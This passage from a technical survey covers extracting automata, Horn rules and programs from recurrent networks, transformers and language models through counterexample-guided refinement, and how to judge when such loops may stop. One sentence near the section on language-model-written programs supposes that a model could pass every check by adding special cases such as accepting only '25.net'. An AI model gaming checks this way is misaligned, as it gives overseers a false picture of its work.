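*Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2019) adapts L\* by adding a tolerance. Two rows of the table count as equal if their corresponding entries differ by no more than, for example, 0.1. A counterexample is a string after which the surrogate's next-symbol probabilities differ from the network's by more than the tolerance. The table holds the probability of the next symbol rather than of the whole string because long strings have very small probabilities. With two equally likely symbols at each step, each 20-symbol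 string has a probability of about one in a million, so the differences between long strings would all fall within the tolerance.

Tolerance makes it harder to decide which prefixes share a state. Suppose the probability of *a* is 0.42 after one prefix, 0.49 after a second and 0.56 after a third. The second is within tolerance of both others, but the first and third differ by 0.14, which is too much. The second could therefore share a state with either of them, and the data don't determine which. Weiss and colleagues group the prefixes by clustering, then split the groups until all members of each group match one another and every transition leads to a single group.

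The method was tested on LSTMs. It recovered the intended automata, with nine, five and four states, from at most two counterexamples for three small artificial languages in which no fixed number of recent symbols is enough to work out the next symbol's probabilities. Networks trained on ten languages from a sequence-prediction competition were harder. For one of these, with a tolerance of 0.1, the loop accepted a single-state surrogate whose most likely next symbol differed from the network's in 37.6% of cases. That language has 20 symbols, so the average probability of a symbol is about 0.05, and two predictions can agree to within 0.1 but still differ on which symbol is most likely. With a tolerance of 0.05 and two other cut-offs switched off, the surrogate had 152 states and the error was 9.3%.

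Apart from that one-state result, the loop never finished on the competition networks, reaching a limit after one to six counterexamples for each. On one language with 33 symbols, a surrogate with 4,999 states differed from the network in its choice of symbol 30.1% of the time. A table of which symbols tend to follow the last few differed only 9.9% of the time, but it had 186,601 entries. Weiss and colleagues note that their algorithm also runs on transformers but that the analogy with an automaton then "breaks down".

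### Intervals instead of a tolerance

*Towards Efficient Active Learning of PDFA* (Mayr, Yovine and colleagues, 2022) replaces the tolerance with fixed intervals. With ten intervals, 0.42 and 0.49 both fall between 0.4 and 0.5, and 0.56 falls in the next one. Each prefix then belongs to exactly one group. But the nearly equal values 0.499 and 0.501 get different states, a disadvantage that Weiss and colleagues had already mentioned.

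Their learner, QuaNT, uses a classification tree like Kearns and Vazirani's. Given a counterexample, QuaNT follows it symbol by symbol until the hypothesis first reaches the wrong state. The prefix just before that point becomes a new state. On randomly generated automata, QuaNT was orders of magnitude faster than a learner based on clustering. Those tests involved no neural networks, and they used an exact equivalence check, which was possible because the target automata were known.

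Intervals also make it clearer when a loop can end. Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine (2024), in *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata*, describe a model over the single symbol *a* whose probability for another *a* is either 0.4 or 0.6, in an order that never settles into a repeating pattern. A one-state automaton that always gives 0.5 is always off by 0.1, so it passes a test with a tolerance of 0.15. Yet this tolerance distinguishes infinitely many of the model's prefixes, because adding the same continuation to any two of them eventually gives 0.4 for one and 0.6 for the other. A learner that gave each of these prefixes its own state would never finish, even though one state is enough. With intervals, if some finite automaton falls in the right interval everywhere, the number of distinguishable prefixes is also finite.

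Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to GPT-2, a 2019 language model that is small by today's standards, in *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning*. Their surrogate describes the model only under two constraints. A small automaton, the *guide*, fixed which phrases the model could produce, and at each step they kept only the two most likely options. In one case, the guide allowed "The man was trained in" or "The woman was trained in", followed by one of ten fields such as medicine or art. The surrogate can show whether the model, under these constraints, associates different fields with men and women.

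The constraints give many continuations a probability of zero. The Omit-Zero learner doesn't distinguish between states that differ only after such continuations. On random automata with 1,000 states, where about 90% of the next-symbol probabilities were zero, Omit-Zero was about 24 times as fast as standard QuaNT.

For GPT-2, the search for counterexamples uses random walks through the hypothesis, which visit only strings that the hypothesis gives positive probability. The walks can still detect that the hypothesis wrongly gives a string zero probability, because they can reach the prefix where GPT-2 gives the next symbol a positive probability and the hypothesis gives it zero. But the walks are samples, so they can miss rare errors.

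A language model reads *tokens*, which can be whole words or parts of words, so someone has to choose how to translate the guide's symbols into tokens. With one setting, GPT-2's tokenizer turns "medicine" into a single token. With another, it produces "med", "ic" and "ine", so the word's probability is the product of three probabilities. The results varied considerably between the two settings. The surrogate therefore describes GPT-2 with a particular tokenizer setting, and a refinement loop that used a different setting would converge on a different surrogate.

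### Small transformers can need enormous automata

In *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) study how large an automaton must be to match a transformer. They use a simplified model called a *unique-hard-attention transformer*, in which each position takes information from only the other position with the highest score. A fixed rule breaks ties in favour of the leftmost or rightmost candidate.

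Every such transformer recognises a regular language, so L\* with an exact teacher would always finish. But the smallest matching automaton can be *doubly exponentially* larger than the transformer. Their construction uses strings that list the contents of a memory, with each cell labelled by its address in binary:

1. With *N* address bits, there are 2^*N* cells. For six bits, that is 64 cells.
2. A transformer can find the cell with a given address by attention, so it can check one version of the memory against the next. Its size only grows polynomially with *N*.
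3. If each cell holds a 0 or a 1, 64 cells have 2^64 possible contents, about 18 billion billion.
4. An automaton reads from left to right. To compare the whole memory with the next version, it needs a different state for each possible content.

With seven bits, the number of contents rises to 2^128. Bergsträßer and colleagues also prove that the increase is at most doubly exponential. Recurrent networks with fixed precision must sometimes be exponentially larger than a transformer to recognize the same language.

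The equivalence query has the same problem. Checking whether two of these transformers are equivalent is *EXPSPACE-complete*, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm solves every case in less than doubly exponential time. The query is just as hard when the surrogate has one state and rejects everything, as the first hypothesis of L\* often does, because answering it means checking whether the transformer accepts any string at all. The shortest counterexample can be doubly exponentially long, so in the worst case a search couldn't write it down.

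An algorithm exists here but may take far too long, whereas for recurrent networks with unlimited precision, no algorithm can settle every case. The result for transformers rules out a fast, exact equivalence check that works for every transformer of this kind. The hard cases are transformers that Bergsträßer and colleagues built by hand, and the proof does not show that training produces anything similar. The machines extracted from Adriaensen and Maene's transformers usually had a handful of states.

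### Extracting once

Some recent methods build an automaton from a transformer without looking for counterexamples afterwards. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, rewrite a one-layer transformer as a recurrent network, then fill a large table of prefixes and suffixes with the network's outputs. They use all strings up to a chosen length as the prefixes and suffixes, whereas L\* adds rows and columns to its table only as needed.

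They then apply singular value decomposition, which finds the few patterns that best account for a large table of numbers. The number of patterns they keep becomes the number of states in a weighted automaton. For two symbols and a maximum length of ten, the table has 2,047 rows and as many columns. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a maximum length of two gives 2.5 billion rows.

Agarwal and colleagues also provide a statistical test of whether two models produce nearly the same distribution of strings. The test could show that an extracted automaton is wrong, but it doesn't identify a string that could be used to correct it.

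In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) tests whether groups of similar vectors inside a transformer act as states. He generated sequences from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between four hidden states and produces a visible symbol in each. He then trained two-layer transformers to predict the symbols, sorted their internal vectors into four clusters, and compared the transitions between clusters with the true transitions between hidden states. In the table, zero means a perfect match.

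| How clearly the symbols reveal the state | Trained transformer | Untrained transformer | Shuffled clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Barely | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

When the symbols clearly revealed the state, the clusters recovered the transitions fairly well, but clusters from an untrained transformer did almost as well. The structure was already in the input and the architecture, so finding it doesn't show that the network learned it. Training clearly helped only in the middle case, where the symbols partly revealed the state. When the symbols barely revealed the state, the clusters did no better than shuffled ones, although the transformer's predictions were still close to the best possible.

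X also replaced a vector with one from another sequence and measured how much the output changed. When the symbols clearly revealed the state, a vector from a different cluster changed the output much more than one from the same cluster. This difference was about a hundred times smaller when the symbols barely revealed the state. A transformer can therefore predict almost perfectly without having clusters that act as a small set of states. An automaton built from clusters that don't act this way might look plausible, and the method would not correct it without a search for disagreements.

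The table shows which of the extraction methods search for counterexamples.

| Work | Source network | Surrogate | Source of counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weiss and colleagues | Recurrent language models | PDFA | Strings sampled from the network and the hypothesis |
| Mayr and colleagues | None, only known automata | PDFA | Exact comparison |
| Carrasco and colleagues | GPT-2 under constraints | PDFA | Random walks through the hypothesis |
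| Zhang and colleagues | BERT and two variants | DFA | Comparison with a recurrent imitation |
| Adriaensen and Maene | One-layer transformers | Moore machine | Search over final vectors |
| da Silva and Yovine | A transformer trained on brackets | Tree automaton | Random trees |
| Agarwal and colleagues | One-layer transformers | Weighted automaton | None, extracts once |
| X | Two-layer transformers | Four clusters with transitions | None, extracts once |

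## Can rules and programs be refined against a language model in the same way?

Logical rules can be refined against a language model in this way. *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models* (Blum, Koudijs and colleagues, 2023) used membership and equivalence queries to extract Horn rules from four language models. The learner first had to be changed because a language model's answers may not fit any set of Horn rules. For programs, counterexample-guided refinement works well when the target is itself a program, but several methods that start from a network extract a program once and only count its disagreements with the network at the end.

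### How counterexamples change a Horn rule

A *Horn rule* requires either that another condition holds whenever certain conditions all hold, or that certain conditions never all hold together. In 1992 Angluin, Frazier and Pitt published a learner for sets of these rules. It starts with no rules, so its first hypothesis accepts every input. If the target rejects a counterexample, the learner adds a rule or removes conditions from the list in an existing one. If the target accepts a counterexample, the learner weakens or removes the rules that wrongly reject it.

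Blum and colleagues turn each input into a sentence such as "… was born after 1970 in Africa and is a dancer", and the language model fills in the missing pronoun. The input also contains a gender, and the model accepts the input if the model's pronoun matches that gender. The table shows a run with made-up answers.

| Counterexample | Model's pronoun | Rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| singer, male, 1951–1970, Europe | She | These four conditions never hold together |
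| singer, male, after 1970, Asia | She | "Singer" and "male" never hold together |
| singer, male, before 1875, Africa | He | If singer and male, then before 1875 and Africa |
| singer, male, before 1875, Europe | He | If singer and male, then before 1875 |

After the second counterexample, the learner keeps only the conditions that both rejected inputs share and queries the model about a singer born at an unknown time in an unknown place. The model still answers "She", so the learner keeps the shorter rule, which rejects 60 inputs, while the first rule rejected one. The last two counterexamples show that the shorter rule is too broad. Under the final rule, the model uses "He" for a singer only if the person was born before 1875. Blum and colleagues extracted this rule from RoBERTa-large, one of the models they tested, in seven of ten runs.

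### Answers that no Horn rules fit

Suppose a network has four yes/no features and accepts an input if *a* is false and at least one of *b* and *c* is true. "*b* or *c*" is not a Horn rule, because it leaves open which of the two holds. Blum and colleagues show that the 1992 learner can then run forever:

1. The network rejects the input in which only *d* is true. The learner adds every Horn rule that would reject it: "if *d*, then *a*", "if *d*, then *b*", "if *d*, then *c*" and "never *d*".
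2. The network accepts the input with *b* and *d*. Only "if *d*, then *b*" survives.
3. The network accepts the input with *c* and *d*, which removes the last rule. The learner is back where it started, and the teacher can return the first counterexample again.

The adapted learner stores the inputs that the network accepted. Horn rules that accept two inputs must also accept the input containing only the features true in both. Here that input has only *d* true, so no set of Horn rules can reject it and accept the other two. The learner records it in a separate list of exceptions as the rule "if *d*, then *a* or *b* or *c*", which rejects only this input.

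Each exception is thus a strictly local patch, and the learner leaves them all out of its final result. It returns only the *Horn envelope*, the strongest set of Horn rules that the network satisfies. In this example, the envelope is the single rule "never *a*", which agrees with the network on 14 of the 16 possible inputs.

With *v* features, *r* rules in the envelope and *k* inputs that the envelope wrongly accepts, the learner needs at most

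(2*v* + 1)(*r* + *k*)

equivalence queries. For 26 features and ten rules, that is 530 if the network follows the rules exactly and 53,530 if there are 1,000 exceptions. The number of exceptions can grow exponentially with the number of features. Blum and colleagues also prove that finding the envelope in polynomial time is as hard as learning arbitrary logical formulas.

### Rules from four language models

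The four models were the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, which predict missing words. The inputs had 26 features, covering five time periods, nine places, ten occupations and two genders. Blum and colleagues answered equivalence queries by random sampling. They stopped each run after 50, 100 or 200 of these queries and repeated it ten times.

With 200 queries, five rules appeared in every run on every model. According to these rules, priests, mathematicians, footballers and bankers are never female, and nurses are never male. The researchers had chosen the ten occupations because an earlier test showed a clear gender bias for them, so the rules confirm a known pattern.

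More queries mostly added narrower rules. With 100 queries, seven rules appeared in at least seven of the ten runs on BERT-base, each linking an occupation to a gender. With 200 queries, all seven appeared in every run, and five narrower rules became common, such as one that excludes male dancers in South America. The average time per run rose from about 3 hours to 12. The loop seems to have found the general pattern first and then spent most of its time on special cases.

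Blum and colleagues judged the rules by how often they recurred and whether they matched the earlier test, not by fidelity. They could have answered every equivalence query exactly by running the model on every possible sentence. There are only 660, made from six time periods, ten places and eleven occupations, counting "unknown" as a value. Even then, the rules would describe the model's answers to only one sentence pattern, and other research has found that changing the tense of such a sentence can change the apparent bias.

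### What programs add and what they cost

A program can use a counter or a loop where a list of rules or states would need a separate entry for every case. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, work with C-RASP, a small programming language designed to express what transformers can compute. Four C-RASP rules recognise balanced parentheses of any depth:

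1. Count the opening parentheses so far.
2. Count the closing parentheses so far.
3. Mark a violation wherever the second count exceeds the first.
4. Accept if there has been no violation and the two counts are equal at the end.

A DFA needs another state for each additional level of nesting. But no C-RASP program can tell whether a string contains an even number of *a*'s, which a DFA can do with two states.

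Jiang and colleagues search for C-RASP programs by randomly changing one rule at a time. They score each program by its errors and size, and sometimes accept a worse one to avoid getting stuck. In one experiment, they searched for a smaller program that behaved the same as a target C-RASP program. A model checker compared each candidate with the target and returned any string on which they differed, and the search used it as a new example. This loop finished within 300 seconds on 15 of 18 languages, after 4 to 27 rounds. For balanced parentheses, a program learned once from examples was correct on 99.5% of held-out strings, while the loop produced a program that the model checker proved equivalent to the target.

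The model checker can compare two programs, but it cannot analyze a trained transformer. If the target were a transformer, the loop would need sampling or guided tests instead and would no longer prove its result. Even with two programs, the checker may never reach an answer, because no algorithm can decide equivalence for all C-RASP programs.

There is also no limit on the number of rounds like the one for L\*, because a counterexample may rule out little more than the program just proposed. Polgreen and colleagues describe two networks for writing programs, and the simpler one can output up to 100 symbols from a vocabulary of 50. That allows about 10^170 sequences, though most are not valid programs.

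### A register automaton refined against a network

In *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) refine a *register automaton*, a surrogate with program-like memory, against a neural network. The automaton can store a few numbers from a sequence and compare later numbers with them. One of their examples recognises a rising market, in which every peak and every trough of a price is higher than the one before. Its three registers store the last trough, the last peak and the previous price. If prices could take 1,000 different values, a DFA might need up to a billion states to remember the same three numbers.

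Their loop only needs the network's outputs, so it also works on transformers:

1. Run the network on sample sequences and search for a small register automaton that gives the same labels.
2. Compare the two on new samples. If they disagree too often, return to step 1 with more data.
3. Where they agree, use an exact checker to look for a similar sequence on which the automaton changes its label.
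4. Run the network on this sequence. If the network keeps its label, the sequence is a counterexample to the surrogate. If the network changes its label too, its decision on the original sequence is itself fragile.

The checker can find counterexamples longer than the original sequence. Its running time is polynomial for a fixed number of registers but grows exponentially with that number. When the loop accepts a surrogate, the guarantee is statistical, as with any PAC test.

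### Extracting a program from a network's internals

Other methods read a program from the network's internal states or weights. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) converted recurrent networks into Python code. They grouped similar hidden states and looked for a pattern in the groups' positions. In a network that adds binary numbers, the states formed four groups, one for each combination of the output bit and the carry bit. In another network, the groups lay on a grid, so they could label each group with a pair of integers and look for a formula instead of listing every pair.

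The method solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model given only examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30, but it failed on 13 of the tasks that the method solved. The researchers ran the extraction once and tested the finished program, but they did not send failed programs back for correction.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, start with a program that reproduces a small transformer exactly if a simpler linear step can replace one of the transformer's operations. This program is exponentially larger than the transformer, so they remove the parts that barely affect the output. They call the result faithful if its predictions match the transformer's at every position that counts on at least 90% of inputs. Rudin's objection about the other 10% applies, because the method measures these disagreements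 but does not search for more or use them to correct the program.

The extraction often produced short programs when the transformer also worked on inputs longer than those in its training data. It did not succeed when the transformer failed on longer inputs, which is where a readable account of the errors would be especially useful.

### Transformers trained to become programs

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, avoid the extraction problem by restricting the transformer from the start. Each attention head reads only a few named variables and follows a simple matching rule. During training, a head can mix several options, but the mixture gradually narrows to one. The finished network translates directly into Python, so there are no disagreements between the program and the network to look for. However, the restrictions reduce performance. Ordinary transformers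 did better on most tasks, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting.

The match is also exact only after the choices have become discrete. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) describes a network saved partway through training, when it solved 90.5% of addition problems. The program extracted from it got all the answer digits right in only 14.2% of cases.

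Lee and colleagues also searched these programs for errors and used what they found to change the training data. They compared each program with the correct answers to its task, since there was no separate source network. One program, which counted how often each number occurs in a list, made no errors on its test set, but a solver found that it output "six" for a list of seven 4s. The program had counted the 4s correctly, but it could not output "seven" because that answer never occurred in the training data.

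Researchers checked a similar model on all 335,922 possible lists and found errors on 42. After they added lists with higher counts and retrained the model from five random starting points, all five versions were correct on every list. The same approach mostly failed for sorting, where there are 19,530 possible lists.

| Training data for sorting | Average number of errors | Error-free versions out of five |
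|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.0 | 0 |
| 45% lists with many repeats | 47.8 | 0 |
| 30% lists with many repeats | 229.8 | 0 |
| 30% lists resembling remaining errors | 33.6 | 0 |
| 30% of both kinds, with more varied ordinary lists | 15.0 | 1 |

The first change was mainly meant to fix five lists, each with six copies of one number, and it corrected all five in every version. But it more than quadrupled the average number of errors. Lee and colleagues suspect that the repeated difficult examples displaced other useful ones. The counterexamples in the counting task had exposed a gap that new data could fill, but those in the sorting task did not reveal one general fault.

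These programs aren't always readable, either. Two that rank numbers by frequency have over 2,000 lines each. Lee and colleagues could explain individual errors in them but did not work out the full ranking method.

### Programs written by language models

A language model can also write the surrogate and revise it after seeing inputs on which the surrogate fails. In 2020, Polgreen and colleagues showed that a much smaller network trying to write programs solved nearly twice as many problems with such counterexamples as without them.

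In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026), the language model writes a regular expression, a short pattern that describes a set of strings, and explains its choice. A teacher returns counterexamples, which go into the next prompt with the old expression and its explanation. The model then has to work out what went wrong. Its new expression often still fails on earlier counterexamples, so an inner loop checks it against all of them and prompts the model to repair it.

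*Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction* (2026) describes a similar loop with 24 hidden tests for each task. Half are strings that the correct expression accepts, and half are strings it rejects, many of them made by small edits such as deleting or swapping characters. The system shows the language model the tests it fails, and once its answer passes every test, the system probes that answer further.

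The choice of failing input may matter too. *Effective LLM Code Refinement via Property-Oriented and Structurally Minimal Feedback* (2025) compares simple and complex failing inputs as feedback for repairing code. It ranks the inputs by token count, running time and number of lines of code executed. The idea is that a simpler failure makes the fault easier to find, much as a shorter counterexample helps a human reader.

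All three works search for failures and feed them back, but their targets are known expressions or programming tasks rather than neural networks. The same loop could imitate a network by getting its labels from forward passes and its failing inputs from guided tests. The language model could then pass every check by adding special cases, such as a line that accepts only "25.net". The scoring used by Jiang and colleagues discourages this, because it ranks a program that gets one string wrong above one that corrects the error by adding more than ten elements.

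## Can the loop stop before surrogate and network fully agree?

A refinement loop can stop early if its user wants to answer only one question about the network, because the surrogate then only has to be good enough to settle that question. A loop that stops for another reason, such as a time limit, also supports some claim about the network, but the claim depends on the stopping rule.

### Refining until one question is settled

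Property-directed verification checks whether a recurrent network obeys a given rule. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) introduced the method, and *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2022) gives a fuller account. The method adapts black-box checking, which runs a model checker on every hypothesis.

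The rule takes the form of a second DFA, the *specification*, which accepts every string that the network is allowed to accept. It can cover only part of the network's task. For example, no DFA can recognise valid XML documents, because their tags nest, but a DFA can check that a matching closing tag appears somewhere after every opening tag. A network that accepts a document with a missing closing tag is wrong.

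Each round goes as follows:

1. L\* proposes a hypothesis.
2. An exact check looks for a string that the hypothesis accepts and the specification forbids. If there is one, the program runs the network on it. If the network accepts the string too, this is a real fault and the loop stops. If the network rejects it, the string is a counterexample to the surrogate, and L\* refines the hypothesis.
3. If the hypothesis accepts no forbidden string, random tests look for a string that the network accepts and the hypothesis rejects. Any such string goes to L\*. If the tests find none, the loop stops and reports that the network satisfies the specification.

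Suppose two networks have learned balanced parentheses, but one wrongly accepts "))". The specification forbids accepting any string that starts with a closing parenthesis. L\* begins by querying the empty string, "(", ")", "((" and "()". Both networks give the same five answers, so L\* builds the same two-state hypothesis for each, and this hypothesis accepts "))". Running the faulty network on "))" confirms that it violates the specification, so its loop ends after six strings.

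The perfect network rejects "))", so L\* builds a three-state automaton that handles one level of nesting and obeys the rule. Random tests may then find the counterexample "(())", and the surrogate keeps gaining levels until the tests fail to find a deeper counterexample. Confirming that a network obeys a rule can take much more work than finding a fault.

Step 3 ignores strings that the hypothesis accepts and the network rejects. If the specification allows these strings, the network doesn't violate it by rejecting them. A surrogate identical to the specification would pass both checks for any network that satisfies the specification, even one that rejects almost everything. The verdict "satisfied" therefore doesn't measure fidelity. It means that the network probably accepts forbidden strings in less than a chosen share of the sampler's draws. Khmelnitsky and colleagues also can't guarantee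 that the loop ends.

### Comparison with random testing and full extraction

Khmelnitsky and colleagues trained LSTMs on 30 random DFAs with up to 30 states and five symbols, and kept the networks with over 95% training accuracy. They made 138 specifications by turning some of each DFA's rejecting states into accepting ones, so each specification allows every string in the target language and some others.

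One study compared three methods, limiting each run to ten minutes. The first, random testing, draws strings and checks each one against the network and the specification. The second extracts a complete surrogate before checking it.

| | Random testing | Extract, then check | Property-directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications for which it found a fault | 122 | 30 | 109 |
| Average time | 92 s | 444 s | 21 s |
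| Average number of membership queries | 286,063 | 3,701,916 | 28,318 |
| Average length of the faulty string | 111 | 7 | 11 |

Checking during refinement was clearly better than extracting first, producing final surrogates with an average of 26 states instead of 319. Compared with random testing, the property-directed method took less than a quarter of the time and found much shorter strings, but it missed at least 13 faults that random testing caught. At least 88% of the specifications were violated, so the experiment mainly measures how well each method finds faults, not how well it confirms that there are none.

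The choice of test strings in step 3 also matters. In another comparison on the same specifications, with a 300-second limit, drawing strings from the hypothesis led to 109 faults, using plain random strings led to 94, and favouring strings near the network's decision threshold led to 30.

Another experiment used seven networks trained to recognise chains of contacts between people, as in tracing an epidemic. The specification allowed any chain in which each person had met the next, regardless of when. The property-directed method found a fault in every network, in 0.4 seconds on average, using two-state surrogates. Two states are too few to describe who met whom in a hospital, but they were enough to find a chain that the network accepted even though it included a contact that never happened. Extracting a surrogate before checking it took about 11 minutes per network and led to faults of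 the same length. Random testing was about as fast as the property-directed method.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues also used the method to confirm that small changes to a string don't alter the network's output. On two simple languages it took 16 seconds on average, while two forms of random testing took 24 and 33. However, they measure failures as a share of all strings. A string of 50 symbols over {a, b} has about 2.4 million variants with up to five changed symbols, out of 1.1 quadrillion strings of that length. A network that misclassified every variant would still meet their limit of 1%, so the limit is meaningful only if failures are measured as a share of the variants.

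### From one fault to a family of faults

In one run, the method found that a network wrongly accepts *abcee*. Reading *abce* returns the surrogate to its starting state, so the surrogate gives the same label however often *abce* repeats before the final *e*. This predicts infinitely many faults: *abcee*, *abceabcee* and so on. Khmelnitsky and colleagues ran the network on the first 100 of these strings, and it accepted them all, although the specification forbids them.

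They automated the search in three steps:

1. Combine the surrogate and the specification into one automaton that tracks the state of both.
2. Follow the faulty string through it and look for loops at each state along the way. A loop returns both automata to the same states, so repeating it gives more strings that the surrogate accepts and the specification forbids.
3. Run the network on the strings with 1 to 100 repetitions. If it accepts more than 20 of them, report a *faulty flow*.

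This procedure found faulty flows for 81 of the 109 faults. Each string the network accepts in step 3 is a real fault, but the other strings in the family are only predicted to be faults. A network's behaviour can change after many repetitions, as it did in the made-up network that stopped recognising the even–even language after 22 *a*'s.

A faulty flow helps explain an error because it identifies the part of the string that can repeat without changing the network's output. Random testing returns single strings, often long, and the user has to find the pattern.

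### Learning the faults directly

*On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, Visca and Yovine, 2020) uses L\* to learn the set of faults, which are strings that the network accepts but a rule forbids, instead of the network's whole language. For each membership query, the program runs the network, checks the rule, and answers "yes" only if the string is a fault. The loop can stop at the first "yes", since that string is a real fault, or go on to build an automaton of all the faults. The rule can be any program, such as one that counts letters in part of a DNA sequence.

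One of their networks labels computer logs as normal or abnormal. In a test on 33,600 logs, it never labelled an abnormal log as normal. But their method found sequences that the network labels as normal even though they contain symbols seen only in abnormal logs. Finding the first such sequence took one to six seconds on average, whereas a full run took seven to ten minutes.

Another network had learned the behaviour of a cruise controller, in which braking must not occur before the driver has accelerated. Mayr and colleagues extracted seven surrogates from it, and five of them broke this rule. They drew 2 million random sequences and found none on which both the network and any of these surrogates broke the rule. Learning the faults directly found none either, so the violations probably came from errors in the surrogates. Property-directed verification runs the network on a forbidden string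 that the surrogate accepts, and this single forward pass shows whether the string is a fault in the network.

### What other stopping rules allow one to claim

| The loop stops when | What its user can claim |
|---|---|
| The network itself breaks the rule | The network has this fault |
| Independent random tests find no counterexample | Disagreements are probably rarer than a stated share of the sampled inputs |
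| A guided search finds no counterexample within its budget | This search, with these settings, found nothing |
| It reaches a maximum number of rounds or states | Nothing about agreement without a separate test |
| Fidelity on fresh inputs reaches a target | Approximate fidelity on inputs of that kind |

A search that finds no counterexample doesn't show that few remain, even if it runs for a long time. This matters for methods that stop when a search finds nothing. Shijubo and colleagues, for example, treat their model of a random system as converged once random sampling finds no difference. Weiss and colleagues extracted a surrogate from a network that had to recognise the digits 1 to 5 in order. Their search took 85 seconds to find the first counterexample, but less than six seconds for each of the next twelve. With a limit of 60 seconds, it would have found no errors in the surrogate.

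A loop with a limit on rounds or states, set to keep the surrogate small, may stop while every search is still succeeding. Mayr and colleagues give a bound for this case. If *k* of *m* random tests in the last round show a disagreement, then with a risk of error of at most δ, the true share of disagreements is no higher than about

(1/(*m* − *k*)) · ln(C(*m*, *k*)/δ),

where C(*m*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tests out of *m*. Five disagreements in 1,000 tests give a limit of 3.5% for δ = 1%. The standard binomial calculation gives a tighter limit of about 1.3%.

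When the loop stops, the last surrogate may not be the best one, as with the toy classifier's refit after a counterexample in the sliver. L\*'s hypotheses can get worse in a different sense. Smetsers, Volpato and colleagues (2014) point out in *Bigger is Not Always Better* that the shortest counterexample to a new hypothesis can be shorter than the shortest one to the previous hypothesis. L\* could replace a surrogate that was correct on all strings of up to nine symbols with a larger one that fails on a string of six.

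Their modified L\* prevents this. *Enhancing Automata Learning by Log-Based Metrics* extends the idea to other measures of quality. One measure counts the further inputs needed to reach an error from states that occur in recorded use, so errors close to normal use count as worse.

### Measuring fidelity after refinement

The counterexamples a loop has collected can't measure its progress. Suppose a surrogate with 40 yes/no features disagrees with the network on 10% of inputs. The user draws 1,000 random inputs, finds 100 disagreements and corrects them one at a time by adding an exception for each. Every round, the user tests the surrogate on the same 1,000 inputs.

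| Exceptions added | Fidelity on collected counterexamples | Fidelity on the reused test set | Fidelity on fresh inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 90% | 90% |
| 50 | 100% | 95% | 90% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 90% |

The 100 exceptions cover a negligible part of the 1.1 trillion possible inputs, so fidelity on fresh inputs doesn't change. If the loop generalised from its counterexamples, that fidelity would rise, but the two middle columns could still have the same values.

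Reusing a test set also causes an error, though a smaller one, if the user only chooses the best surrogate with it. Suppose 20 surrogates all have a true fidelity of 90% but make their mistakes on different inputs. On a test set of 1,000 inputs, the best of them will score about 92% by luck. The user should therefore choose the surrogate with one sample and measure its fidelity on another that the loop has never used. If the surrogate and network disagree on 50 of 10,000 inputs in the second sample, fidelity is 99.5%, give or take about 0.14 percentage points.

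An average error can be correct and still hide large errors where they matter most. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) fitted simple surrogates to a small network's behaviour around 50 inputs and tested them on separate samples. The mean squared difference between the surrogates' and the network's probabilities was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood, but 0.109 close to the inputs the surrogates were meant to explain.

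Burger also compares each surrogate with a simple reference model:

skill = 1 − (surrogate's disagreement / reference's disagreement)

Suppose a network accepts 1% of random strings. An automaton that rejects everything then has 99% fidelity. A surrogate with 99.5% fidelity has a skill of 0.5, because it removes only half of the trivial automaton's errors.

### What to report

Readers can judge an extracted surrogate only if they know how the loop searched and why it stopped. A report on one should state:

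- **The counterexample oracle and its settings.** For random tests, these include the sampling distribution. For a search over hidden states, they include the first partition.
- **The input domain.** This means the alphabet, the greatest length tested and any inputs left out. For a language model, it also includes the tokenizer settings.
- **The budget and what ended the loop.** A search that ran to completion and found nothing is different from one that ran out of time.
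- **The last counterexample.** The report should give the input, the round, and how much searching followed without another find. In the digit-order example, the search found its last listed counterexample, "eipn11", in under six seconds, and the run ended at its time limit. The 118-state surrogate was therefore unfinished, despite its high fidelity on random strings.
- **Size and fresh fidelity at each round.** If the surrogate grows from 100 to 1,000 states while fidelity on fresh inputs stays the same, the added states are correcting inputs that this sample rarely includes.
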